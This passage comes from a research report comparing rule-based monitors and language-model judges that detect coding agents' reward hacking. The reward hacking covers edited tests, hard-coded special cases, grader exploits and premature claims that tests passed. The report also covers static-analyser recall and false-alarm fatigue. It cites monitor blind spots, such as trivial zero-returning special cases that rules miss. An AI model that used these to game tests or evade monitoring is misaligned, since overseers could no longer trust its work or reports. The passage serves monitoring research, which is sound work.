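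The rule detects access exactly, but that conclusion depends on the designers' decision to count every access as cheating. The paper describes a note in the folder as a sign that agents shouldn't explore it, but the published text of the note only explains what the folder contains. In the runs without a warning, no instruction prohibited opening the files. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests, explained how this had helped and offered to redo the work without them. The rule treats this the same as secretly copying the answer. It would also flag an agent that opened a file by accident while searching the whole project.

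Even explicit bans can leave room for interpretation. When GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents, it reasoned that running the files might still be allowed. Roth and colleagues acknowledge in their earlier paper that task descriptions rarely list everything an agent may or may not do, and that a record of actions doesn't always show whether the agent meant to cheat.

These experiments show that a rule can measure misconduct very reliably when someone has defined that misconduct as a recorded event. But in ordinary projects, nobody has listed the shortcuts in advance, and opening a test file is usually a normal part of the job. A company could plant decoys in its projects, such as fake passwords that no honest task requires, but these would detect only agents that touched them.

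A low rate of one kind of shortcut is also weak evidence about the rate of others. Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on two existing benchmarks. In ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task description, the models cheated in 78–100% of tasks. In EvilGenie, another test of reward hacking in coding, they cheated in at most 2%. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often on the planted files but least often on ImpossibleBench.

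### How many real bugs static analysers find

Researchers have tested static analysers most thoroughly on security flaws, using old versions of programs in which people later found a vulnerability. These tests show how far existing rules fall short on code, but they don't measure how well rules detect misconduct by agents.

An older paper, *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers*, ran six analysers on 27 projects with 192 known vulnerabilities. Individual tools missed between 47% and 80% of the vulnerabilities. Combining tools reduced the miss rate to between 30% and 69%, but raised the share of flagged functions by 15 percentage points.

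Even these results may be too favourable. *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (Hassler, Görz and Lipp, 2025) used a similar method to test five analysers on 112 known C and C++ vulnerabilities. It counted a vulnerability as detected if a tool reported a similar type of error in the vulnerable function, and by this measure the tools together detected 40. The researchers then read the relevant warnings and found that only 12 of the 40 detections would have led a reviewer to the actual bug.

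Later studies used different code and different definitions of detection:

| Study | Code tested | What counted as a detection | CodeQL | Semgrep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassler and colleagues | 112 vulnerabilities in C and C++ | A person confirmed that the warning identified the bug | 7% | 2% |
| *PyFlow* (2026) | 108 vulnerabilities in Python | A warning of the right type in the right function | 32% | 41% |
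| *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) | Code written by language models | A warning about the flaw that people had labelled | 34% | 54% |
| Tang and colleagues | 9,863 vulnerable versions of C and C++ projects | Any qualifying warning in the files that the fix changed | 21% | 47% |

*PyFlow* also introduced its own analyser, which found 48% of the Python vulnerabilities, the highest share of the nine tools tested. It found 86% on artificial examples. It missed some of the artificial ones because the code built the names of object attributes at runtime, which soundy analysers often handle badly.

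The figures from Tang and colleagues, published in November 2026, are the newest and cover by far the most cases. Tang and colleagues also ran the tools on the same projects after developers had fixed the vulnerabilities. CodeQL flagged 20.7% of vulnerable versions and 21.3% of fixed ones, while Semgrep flagged 46.5% and 47.9%. If the tools had mostly been detecting the known vulnerabilities, they should have flagged the vulnerable versions more often. Some warnings on fixed versions may point to other real bugs, but a warning still gave almost no information about whether the known vulnerability was present.

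A 2024 release of CodeQL gave the same overflow warning for HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic, before and after a security fix, because the fix concerned an empty header field and didn't change the flagged line. Between the 2021 and 2026 releases of CodeQL, the share of vulnerable code versions it flagged rose from 7.1% to 20.7%, and the share of fixed versions it flagged rose from 7.5% to 21.3%.

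The immediate cause of such low recall is that nobody has written rules for most bugs. Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026), in *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, reviewed 246 security analysers and found that most target only a limited set of weaknesses. Rice's theorem doesn't explain the low recall, because under the theorem an analyser can still catch every error if it accepts enough false alarms, and can still get excellent results on ordinary code.

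Rules could express much more than they currently do. *Can Static Analysis Tools Find More Defects?* (It Will Never Work in Theory, 2023) summarises a study in which Sahar Mehrpour and Thomas LaToza rewrote problems found in code review as rules. They estimated that static analysis might detect up to three quarters of all bugs. This is an estimate of potential, because it is easier to write a rule for a known bug than to anticipate the next one.

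Language models can look for flaws without a rule for each. *RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) compared rule-based and language model scanners on 26 deliberately vulnerable Python applications. The score ran from 0 to 100 and gave recall nine times the weight of precision. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 51.7, and the best rule-based tool, Semgrep, scored 17.7. Pellew and Raza's company sells a competing scanner, which came first with 73.0. They published their data so that others could check the results. However, the applications are public teaching material, so the models may have seen descriptions of the flaws during training.

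## Detection rates when both are tested on the same agent runs

To compare how well the monitors detect misconduct rather than flawed code, researchers must test both on the same runs and already know which agents cheated.

### Tasks that no honest agent can pass

Ghosh obtained such runs for Truthgate by giving agents impossible tasks from ImpossibleBench. Each task gives the agent a description of one Python function to write and a file of tests. In the impossible versions, the tests contradict the description or each other, so a function that follows the description fails. Any run that passes must therefore have cheated, and nobody has to work out what the agent intended. Passes on the original, solvable versions served as honest runs.

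Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of its impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. Ghosh counted these passes as cheats and added nine more from runs in which the prompt warned of an AI reviewer, for a total of 55 cheats to compare with 202 honest runs.

The rule-based monitor used the host record to flag changes to test files, new files that affect how tests run, reads outside the project directory, interference with the harness, attempts to use the network, and values copied from the tests into the solution. Ghosh also ran the original, correct tests on every solution but left them out of the comparison, because on impossible tasks they flag every pass automatically. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, read the full record, the agent's final report alone, or the report with a list of changed files. A simple keyword search provided a baseline.

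| Monitor | Cheats flagged (of 55) | Honest runs flagged (of 202) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, full record | 55 | 5 |
| Judge, final report only | 55 | 5 |
| Judge, report and list of changed files | 55 | 4 |
| Rules on the host record | 27 | 5 |
| Keyword search, full record | 13 | 10 |
| Keyword search, final report only | 0 | 0 |

These results differed from Ghosh's prediction, registered before the runs, that the host record would catch cheats the judge missed. In a pilot with 11 cheats, the judge caught all 11 and the rules caught one. After the pilot, Ghosh added the rule about copied values and predicted that it would catch at least 80% of cheats. It caught 20 of the 44 cheats outside the pilot, or 45%.

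These misses come from the difficulty in case B, where the agent adds a special case for a test's input. A rule that looks for test inputs in the new code works if the input is distinctive, such as a particular pair of numbers. But it missed lines that return 0 when a value is 0, because zero appears in almost every program and a rule that matched it would constantly flag legitimate code. It also missed solutions in which the agent had adjusted the general method until it happened to produce the test's expected answer, since these may contain no copied value. A judge can compare the function with its description and detect that they don't match.

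A stricter version of the rule, which required the whole input of a failed test to appear in one of the agent's edits, did worse and caught none of the 55 cheats. Only nine final solutions contained a complete input, and in all nine the agent had written the code through shell commands, for which the study kept no history of file changes.

The rules' recall also varied between conditions. They caught 26 of 41 cheats by Sonnet and Haiku under the ordinary prompt, but only one of nine when the prompt announced a reviewer. Ghosh warns against taking this as evidence that the models were hiding their cheating. The nine cheats contained fewer copied values, but they were no harder for a reader to spot, and the judge caught them all.

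On honest runs, both monitors flagged only things that had really happened. Three of the judge's five flags were for agents that had adapted their code to fit a faulty test in one of the supposedly solvable tasks, and the other two were for attempts to install a software package. All five of the rules' flags were for attempts to access the network, which the operating system's count confirmed.

### How far the 55 out of 55 can be trusted

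The judge had an easy task because the agents admitted their cheats when asked. At the end of each run, Ghosh asked the agent to report what it had changed and anything the user should know, and in all 55 cases the agent named its special case. The judge's perfect score on the reports alone therefore reflects the agents' candour as much as the judge's ability. The full record probably contained the same admissions, because the reports were among its signed events. Sonnet and Opus disclosed none of their 52 cheats without being asked, so a monitor in ordinary use couldn't rely on admissions. The judge doesn't seem to need them, though, since it also caught scripted cheats that came with a false explanation.

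Sonnet 5.5 was the judge and also committed 47 of the 55 cheats. It might have found its own habits unusually easy to recognise, which would make the result too favourable, though it wasn't lenient towards its own work. A judge from another company would have been a better test.

A more basic limit is that every cheat was some kind of special case. None of the agents left an edited test behind, added files to influence the tests or interfered with the harness, so most of the rules had nothing to detect. The comparison is therefore mainly between a judge and one rule, on the kind of cheating that is hardest for rules to detect.

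A later pilot of 40 runs provides a little evidence in the other direction. The judge missed a network attempt, probably an automatic check for software updates, that the operating system had counted. In five other runs, the agent's first command wrote both the function and a report that the tests passed, before any test had run. The judge flagged none of these reports. The rule for such claims originally flagged only one, because it misread some test results and some of the agents' sentences, but it flagged all five after Ghosh corrected it. The agents had all replaced these reports with honest ones by the end, so the judge may have been right not to flag them.

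### Hidden tests and edited files

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), first published in November 2025 and revised in May 2026, tested a judge that had no confession to read. Agents received 154 hard programming problems, along with a file of test cases and a script to run them. The agents could edit both. Three detectors were applied to runs by Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. The first flagged any change to the test files. The second ran test cases the agents had never seen and flagged solutions that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. The third was a judge that read the problem and the final solution, but not the trace.

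The hidden tests did not detect hacks reliably. On the 145 problems with clear specifications, the researchers found five explicit hacks by the three agents, and the hidden tests flagged at most two of them. Claude Code sometimes hard-coded only a few answers, so its solution also failed the visible tests and looked like an ordinary wrong answer. The hidden tests also flagged four legitimate solutions, each for failing a single hidden case. Three of Claude Code's shortcuts didn't solve the general problem but passed every test because the problem's tests were weak.

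The check for edited files mostly flagged routine cleanup. In six runs, Gemini solved the task correctly but deleted the test script, apparently because training had taught it to remove test files after use. In another run, Gemini altered the script. Gabor and colleagues classed this as reward hacking, although the solution also passed under the original script. The check can't detect hard-coded answers, because the agent can write those without touching the test files.

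For the judges, the researchers reported errors on the 308 runs by Codex and Claude Code:

| Judge | False alarms, clear problems | Misses, clear problems | False alarms, ambiguous problems | Misses, ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (new) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

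In the nine ambiguous problems, the tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the description. Gabor and colleagues consider nearly all of GPT-5's errors on those problems defensible readings of unclear cases.

The low error counts are based on very few hacks. The paper gives the total as 12, although its breakdown adds up to 11, and only four of those were on clear problems. A judge that catches four out of four could have a true recall of little more than 50%. People also reviewed only the runs that at least one detector had flagged, plus a sample of the others, so a hack that every detector missed would probably not appear in the count. But all these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and current models would probably do better.

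### A judge that did worse than chance

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. The researchers collected 456 agent runs from three benchmarks and had three annotators review each one for reward hacking. They then gave a model the task description, trace and score for a sample of these runs and asked it to label each one yes or no for reward hacking, with reasons. Its label was correct in 36.4% of individual trials. By majority vote over three trials, it missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs.

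The evidence given to the judge explains part of the result, but a weak model can't, because the study used Claude Opus 5 with high reasoning effort. In Truthgate, the judge could see the whole cheat by comparing the function, its description and the contradictory test. In BenchShield, the decisive facts were often in the grader's source code, the task's configuration or the record of how the score was computed, all of which the researchers withheld from the judge. For example, some agents tried to exploit a feature of their workspace that the grader ignored. The annotators could settle these cases only because the grader's output was still available.

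However, missing evidence alone should push a judge towards guessing, and this one did worse. The percentages fit a sample of 40 hacking runs and 40 honest ones, with 14 hacks caught and 25 honest runs flagged. That makes

(14 + 15) / 80 ≈ 36%

correct, and a coin toss would do this badly only about one time in a hundred. The judge flagged honest runs more often than hacking ones, so reversing its verdicts would have made it right about 64% of the time.

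A likely reason is that the judge and the annotators used different definitions of cheating. Truthgate's labels require no judgment, because any pass on an impossible task counts as cheating. Zheng and colleagues point out that benchmarks differ in how they classify failed attempts at cheating, minor breaches of a restriction, and honest solutions that follow an abandoned exploit. Their annotators had a written specification for such cases. A judge could describe a run accurately and still contradict that specification by treating a failed exploit as harmless or an abandoned one as cheating. The selection of runs may also have mattered, if the honest ones looked unusually suspicious.

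The 36.4% figure looks unusual next to other results. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six untrained judges on 5,021 transcripts from six public datasets. The two best judges that covered the whole collection were correct about 93% of the time, even though both were small, cheap models. The best had an AUC of 0.962. AUC is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

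Those judges did worse on runs like those in BenchShield. On the two datasets with long sequences of tool use, the accuracy of the four strongest fell by 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points, and their recall fell by about 25 to 28 points. They were right on at least 98% of cases in which a model had altered the code that computed its reward, but on only 54–72% of cases in which it had interfered with the surrounding system. The 54–72% range is rough because it is based on at most 43 cases. Quan and colleagues didn't test any rule-based analysis.

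Zheng and colleagues report that their system, which has the host-side evidence, was right 96% of the time, but this excludes 18 of the 144 runs, on which it gave no verdict. If those count as failures, it was right on 121 runs, or 84%. The runs also differed from the judge's sample, and many of the honest ones were reference solutions or runs with guidance on how to solve the task honestly.

The 96% measures rules and language models together, because the system also sends selected evidence to language models. In one run, the agent was asked to write a program that grades mathematical answers, but submitted one that looked up the expected verdicts. Submitting a program was part of the task, so the rules about forbidden actions found no violation. A language model that read the program detected that it didn't grade the answers. The experiment therefore supports giving monitors better evidence,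 but it gives little reason to prefer either rules or judges for reading that evidence.

### Editable and read-only tests

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly how the type of cheating affects each monitor. A small model, Qwen3-8B, attempted programming problems in two settings. In one, the agent could edit both its solution and the tests, and 98.2% of its cheats changed the tests, as in case A. In the other, the tests were read-only, so the agent could cheat only inside the solution, as in case B. The paper mainly studies a monitor that reads the agent's internal activations, but it compares this monitor with static analysis and with a judge that also runs on Qwen3-8B.

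The table gives AUC, which Jiang and colleagues computed separately for each problem and then averaged:

| Monitor | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|
| Flag for any edit to the tests | 0.920 | 0.500 |
| 15 features of the change to the tests | 0.988 | 0.500 |
| 22 features, including test values in the solution | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Prompted Qwen3-8B judge | 0.672 | 0.995 |

The program analysis monitor's 15 features come from syntax trees and describe changes such as removed test cases and altered expected answers. If the agent can't change the tests, every run has the same features, so the monitor performs exactly at chance. Adding features that detect test inputs and outputs in the solution fixes most of the problem. The language model judge performs almost perfectly on solutions with hard-coded answers but does worse on edited tests.

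A plausible rule can also fail by including one condition too many. One rule flagged runs in which the agent edited the tests and then passed. It scored 0.502 when the tests were editable, close to chance. Most cheating attempts in that setting failed, so the requirement to pass excluded them, even though the study counts failed attempts as misconduct.

The static monitors are stronger than ordinary hand-written rules would be because they use logistic regression, which learned how to weight each feature from 133,009 labelled runs. Most of the labels came from another judge, GPT-5.4, which could see the same syntax-tree comparison of the tests. This gives the static features an advantage, although a person who audited 305 labels with help from a language model agreed with 97% of them.

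The agents' prompts also help explain why test values were much more informative here than in Truthgate. Jiang and colleagues told the agent to pass "by any means necessary" and, in the read-only setting, explicitly allowed it to print the expected outputs. An agent with that permission has little reason to write anything subtler than a list of answers. Without that permission, the share of read-only runs with a shortcut fell from about 22% to 0.9%.

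The judge's low score on edited tests may likewise reflect the small model more than judges in general. GPT-5.4's labels for the same kind of edits agreed closely with the audit. But GPT-5.4 needed far more computation than the static features, which take about a millisecond on one processor thread. Even the small judge took 36 milliseconds on a high-end graphics chip.

### Narrow and broad questions

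Some researchers decide in advance which violations to detect with rules and which with judges. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) defined 11 kinds of violation by coding agents and used programs to detect seven of them. These programs compare syntax trees or lists of files to find, for example, a changed function signature or a file that the agent deleted without being asked. A judge read the logs to detect the other four. To check the judges, the researchers had three people label 200 runs and took the majority label.

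| Violation | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading too few files or unnecessary ones | 96.5% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Unnecessary changes to the environment | 92.5% | 98.0% | 74.0% |
| Excessive use of resources | 93.5% | 98.0% | 48.0% |
| Failing to do what the task asked | 72.0% | 68.5% | 70.5% |

All three judges agreed with people on at least 85% of runs when they only had to check whether the agent had read the files on a given list. The first two models agreed with people least often on whether the agent had done its task, which required following a long log from start to finish. This fits Xu's earlier finding that judges improve when their instructions specify exactly what to check.

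When violations are rare, even a judge that never flags anything agrees with people on most runs. The agreement figures for resources and the environment therefore can't show how many violations the judges would catch.

Do and colleagues didn't compare their programs with a judge on the same violations. The programs couldn't always determine whether an agent had meant to change a text file, because running code sometimes altered text files as a side effect, so the researchers had to inspect those cases by hand. Several checks also compare the agent's work with a correct version of the project, which an ordinary developer doesn't have outside a benchmark.

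### Faults that researchers plant

Rules look best when researchers plant the faults themselves. In *Parsing the Stream*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) put 48 faults into 30 artificial traces, and a set of rules caught every fault with no false alarms. Pakhomov and Nijkamp treat this only as a check that their software works as designed. On real sessions, a rule that flags bursts of tool use also fired on runs that legitimately needed many tools.

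To plant a fault automatically, a researcher has to describe it precisely enough for a program to produce it, and that description is most of what a rule needs to detect it. Tests on planted faults can therefore expose programming mistakes in a rule, but they can't show whether real agents fail in the ways the researcher described. Similarly, the security scanner PyFlow did far better on artificial vulnerabilities than on real ones.

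Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested monitors on natural failures and a larger number of planted ones, such as endless loops or corrupted tool results. The study covers 2,823 runs by general tool-using agents, so it is less relevant to coding than the others.

Some of Dubey's monitors are fixed checks. One recomputes the agent's reported total from the tool results it received, and another confirms that the agent made every required call. Together they caught 96% of failures and flagged none of 63 healthy runs. The first check alone caught 60%. On the same runs, a statistical monitor, which learns what healthy runs look like and flags runs that differ, caught 54% of failures and flagged 17% of healthy runs. The fixed checks did nearly as well on 120 later runs. They suit these tasks because the answer is a number calculated in a known way. For a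 coding agent, the closest equivalent would be rerunning the tests and comparing the result with the agent's claim.

Dubey compared a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the statistical monitor but not with the fixed checks. The judge caught 54.8% of failures and flagged 5.2% of healthy cases. It caught every case in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of cases with corrupted context, while the statistical monitor caught all of the corrupted-context cases. The statistical monitor's result on corrupted context depends heavily on the setting. In other collections of runs, it caught no more than 20% of cases in which a tool returned the wrong document and no more than half of those with malformed data.

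Natural failures were harder for the statistical monitor. It caught one of three cases in which an agent had made something up, and its scores separated failed runs from healthy ones no better than chance. A simple rule still caught all seven runs in which the agent had silently given up, a natural failure with an obvious sign. The rule checked whether the final step was empty or contained only a tool call.

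### Results by type of misconduct

The table lists the studies that come closest to testing both kinds of monitor on the same behaviour. None of them compared the two on overreach like that in case C, where the verdict depends on what the user had permitted.

| Type of misconduct | Better monitor | Rules or static features | Judge | Source and main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special case written for a failing test (case B) | Judge | 27 of 55 caught | 55 of 55 caught | Ghosh: the agents admitted the cheat when asked for a report |
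| Hard-coded answers, tests editable, clear specification | Judge | At most 2 of 4 caught by hidden tests, none by the edit check | 4 of 4 caught by GPT-5 | Gabor and colleagues: only four cases |
| Hard-coded or special-cased answers, tests read-only | Judge, slightly | AUC 0.973 | AUC 0.995 | Jiang and colleagues: the prompt allowed hard-coding |
| Edited tests (case A) | Static features | AUC 0.991 | AUC 0.672 | Jiang and colleagues: trained features against a small judge |
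| Reporting passing tests before running any | Rules | 5 of 5 flagged after a correction | 0 of 5 flagged | Ghosh: the agents later corrected their reports |
| Attempted network use | Rules | 1 of 1 caught | 0 of 1 caught | Ghosh: a single case, probably an automatic update check |
| Exploiting a benchmark's files or grader | Unclear | 96% of verdicts correct, with help from language models | 36.4% correct from the trace and score | Zheng and colleagues: different runs and different evidence |

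## False alarms and what they do to the people who receive them

A false alarm counts as one error in a detection study, but it also interrupts the developer who receives it. After enough interruptions, many developers stop reading alarms, including the correct ones. Much of the evidence for this is older than coding agents and comes from companies that ran static analysers on ordinary code.

### Three meanings of "false positive"

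People who build analysers call a report a false positive if it is wrong, for example if it warns of a division by zero that can't happen. Developers often use the term for any report they didn't want to see. Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues described this mismatch at Google in *Tricorder* (2015) and introduced the term "effective false positive" for any report the developer chooses not to act on.

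A correct warning can still be an effective false positive, which is a report that leads the developer to make no change to the code. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes a check that warned developers when they passed the wrong number of arguments to a text-formatting function. About once a week, someone complained that the warning was mistaken. The paper reports that the warning was right every time, because the developers had used placeholders that the function ignored. The team rewrote the message to say that the function accepts only `%s`, and the complaints stopped.

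Google doesn't count an analyser's report of a nonexistent bug as an effective false positive if the developer makes the suggested change anyway because it improves the code's readability.

Monitors of agents also produce correct but unwanted reports, such as the five flags that Ghosh's rules raised when honest agents actually tried to access the network. Google's book on its engineering practices, hosted by Abseil, says that developers react to unimportant or misunderstood warnings the same way they react to wrong ones. Predicting whether developers will keep using a monitor therefore requires knowing how many of its alarms they consider useless, as well as how many are wrong.

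This report defined the false-positive rate earlier as the share of harmless cases that a monitor flags. In writing about static analysis, the same phrase usually means the share of reports that are false, which is one minus precision. Coverity and Google set limits on this second measure for their tools. A monitor can do very well on one measure and very badly on the other.

### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

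Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. The table applies the error rates Anthropic published for auto mode in March 2026, using the recall figures for overeager actions.

| | False-positive rate | Recall | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 93.4% | 849 | 9 | 99% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 83% | 40 | 8 | 83% |

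A person who spent 30 seconds reviewing each alarm would need about seven hours if only the first stage were used. With both stages, they would need 24 minutes, but about one more dangerous action would get through.

Even the better version is far from what developers have accepted in the past. Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are false is

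f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + rb].

To keep this share at or below some limit q, the monitor needs

f ≤ [q / (1 − q)] × [rb / (1 − b)].

With Google's limit of 10%, a recall of 83% and one dangerous action in 1,000, the false alarm rate f can be at most 0.009%, or less than one false alarm per 10,000 harmless actions. Auto mode's rate of 0.4% is more than 40 times that.

The base rate of one in 1,000 is invented. At the earlier estimate of one in 5,000, which is based on Transluce's figure of 2% bad sessions, the same monitor would raise about 20 false alarms for every correct one.

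### What developers did with earlier analysers

Coverity started selling a static analyser in 2002, and by the end of 2009 about 700 customers had licensed it for more than a billion lines of code. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010) draws on this experience rather than on a controlled study. It reports that problems arose easily when more than 30% of reports were false. Developers ignored the tool and missed true bugs among the false reports. They also dismissed complicated but correct reports as false, which reduced their trust further. Coverity aimed to keep the share of false reports below 20% for its established checks. People also tended to dismiss the tool if roughly the first three reports they saw were wrong.

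Some developers rejected reports that were clearly correct. In one meeting, a programmer disputed a report about code that wrote to the fifth position of a list with room for four. He or she insisted that the language allowed this and, after a heated argument, offered to "agree to disagree".

Coverity responded partly by reporting less. It abandoned some analyses because users couldn't follow the results, and for many years it left out checks for concurrency errors, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time and interfere with each other. According to Bessey and colleagues, these errors were not very hard to find but were hard to explain to users. The fear of false alarms, including correct reports that looked false, therefore reduced the tool's recall.

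False reports also accumulate. Reid's *False positives over time* summarises a 2005 paper by Andy Chou, a founder of Coverity, who noticed that developers fix the real defects and leave the false reports in place. Suppose an analyser gives 100 reports and 80 are correct. If the developers fix 70 of those, 30 reports remain and 20 of them are false. The share of false reports has risen from a fifth to two thirds without any change in the analyser. Chou listed several remedies, such as marking false reports so that they don't come back, and Coverity chose to rank its reports so that the most useful came first.

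For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers for 40 to 60 minutes each and had most of them use an analyser while explaining what they were doing. Sixteen were professionals at one large company and four were graduate students with industry experience. All of them thought static analysis was worthwhile in principle, but false positives and badly presented warnings put them off using it. All but one had found results hard to understand. One developer said that sifting through a tool's warnings was so arduous that a glance at the list made him give up. Johnson and colleagues recommended that tools help developers fix problems as well as point them out. The interviews can help explain why developers abandon a tool, but 20 people are too few to show how common this is.

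Google has published figures from its three attempts, starting in 2006, to introduce FindBugs, an analyser for Java programs. At first the tool ran every night and listed its findings on a separate web page, which few engineers visited. Then, in May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings. They filed bug reports for 1,746 of them but fixed only 640. By Google's later definition, the 84% of reviewed warnings that weren't fixed were effective false positives. Many of these were still real bugs, since engineers had filed reports for at least 1,106 of them but decided they weren't worth repairing.

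In its third attempt, Google showed the findings as comments on code awaiting review. It stopped in 2011 because developers had lost trust in the tool over its effective false positives, and because they could customise their results, so colleagues saw different warnings on the same code. By 2014 only 35 developers at Google used the command-line version, 20 of them just once.

### Google's remedies

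Google now shows warnings at two points, with a different limit for each. Checks that run when a developer compiles code (turns it into a runnable program) stop the work if they find a problem, so Google allows them no effective false positives. Before switching on such a check, the team fixes every existing case of the problem in the company's code, which also prevents old reports from piling up. Checks that appear during code review may have up to 10% effective false positives. Sadowski admits choosing this number "somewhat arbitrarily", though it seems to suit developers and matches the limit at other companies.

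Google enforced the limit with two buttons on each review comment. Clicking "Please fix" asks the author to make the change, and clicking "Not useful" sends a complaint to the team that owns the check. If complaints exceed 10% of fix requests, Google turns the check off until its owners improve it. In January 2018, developers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times, a ratio of roughly 5%.

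That ratio isn't the share of warnings that developers ignore. In 2015 the system was already producing about 93,000 results a day, so most warnings probably get no click. Some developers will have fixed the problem without clicking, and others will have read the comment and moved on. The buttons are more useful for finding the worst checks than for measuring how many warnings help.

Early warnings also seem more important to the people who get them. Google surveyed developers who had run into a problem while compiling and others who had received a proposed fix for the same kind of problem in code already in the shared codebase. The first group considered 74% of the problems real, compared with 21% for the second. Sadowski and colleagues attribute the gap to testing and review, which have usually removed the serious errors by the time code reaches the codebase. Developers are also reluctant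 to change code that already works. Facebook, too, identified code review as a key moment for showing the results of its analyser, Infer.

A monitor's warning that an agent has weakened a test is easy to act on while the agent is still working or the change is under review. In a weekly report on finished sessions, the same warning would probably do as badly as Google's web page of findings.

### Approval prompts in coding agents

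Before auto mode, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action that no rule had already allowed. Each prompt was in effect an alarm from a simple rule that flagged any action not on a list. If one in a thousand flagged actions is dangerous, 99.9% of the prompts are false alarms, far above the rate at which Coverity's customers stopped paying attention.

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and takes this as a sign that many people click without reading. The approval rate alone doesn't show that, because if nearly all commands are harmless, a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a task, so they are willing to disagree with the agent when the question seems worth their time. But plans are also more likely than single commands to need changes.

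Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers, who used Claude Code in a test environment rather than on their own projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

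The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 (89.6%), only six more than auto mode alone.

Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands over time, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change with the length of the session.

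Anthropic, which sells auto mode, commissioned this study, and parts of the design favour the product. The testers had no files of their own to lose, so they may have been more careless than developers are at work. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest. The results also leave out how many harmless commands the testers and auto mode each refused, and a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Even with these caveats, 13.6% is low. At the start of a session, before the testers had much chance to tire, the figure was still only 17%, which means that five in six dangerous commands got through. Habits from earlier work may explain that, or the testers may not have recognised the danger.

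Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, accepted that constant requests for confirmation wear people out and that auto mode is an improvement. He also pointed out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the commands, and asked for independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resistance to prompt injection.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. It used a model to identify those with serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. These made up 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their projects and habits. Neither figure is a rate for ordinary use, because the sample included only flagged sessions.

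### Rules that switch the alarm off

Users can stop the prompts by writing an allow rule, and many have written very broad ones. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created an allow rule for shell commands. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter, a program such as Python that runs whatever code it receives. If these are shares of all users, as seems likely from the totals, almost every user with an allow rule lets the agent do nearly anything. 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

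An agent may run a dozen small Python scripts in an hour, all harmless, and the user has to approve each one. A rule that allows all Python commands ends the interruptions, but it also allows a script that deletes the project. The rule stays in force in later sessions, when the user may have forgotten about it. It can do more harm than a tired user's approval of one bad command, because it removes the check from every later command of that type.

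Auto mode suspends these rules, and Anthropic presents it as a way to protect users without tiring them. One of its examples is the payroll company Gusto, which adopted auto mode because the prompts were making its engineers more likely to turn off the checks. About 10% of Gusto's sessions included a denial, which Anthropic calls evidence that the judge is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks".

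The figure doesn't show whether Gusto's denials were mostly correct or mostly false, because that depends on how many actions the judge reviews per session. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, wrongful denials alone would affect 10% of sessions if each had about 26 judged actions. Somebody would have to read a sample of the denials to find out how many were wrong.

### A code reviewer tuned for precision

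OpenAI applied the lessons of static analysis to a language model. Its code reviewer reads a pull request and comments on possible bugs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they deliberately gave up some recall for precision, because developers bypass a noisy tool, and a tool that nobody uses protects nothing. They aim for comments that maximise

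P(correct) × S − V − P(incorrect) × F,

where S is the cost that a correct comment saves, V is the cost of checking it and F is the damage from a false alarm. If p is the probability that a comment is correct, posting it is worthwhile when

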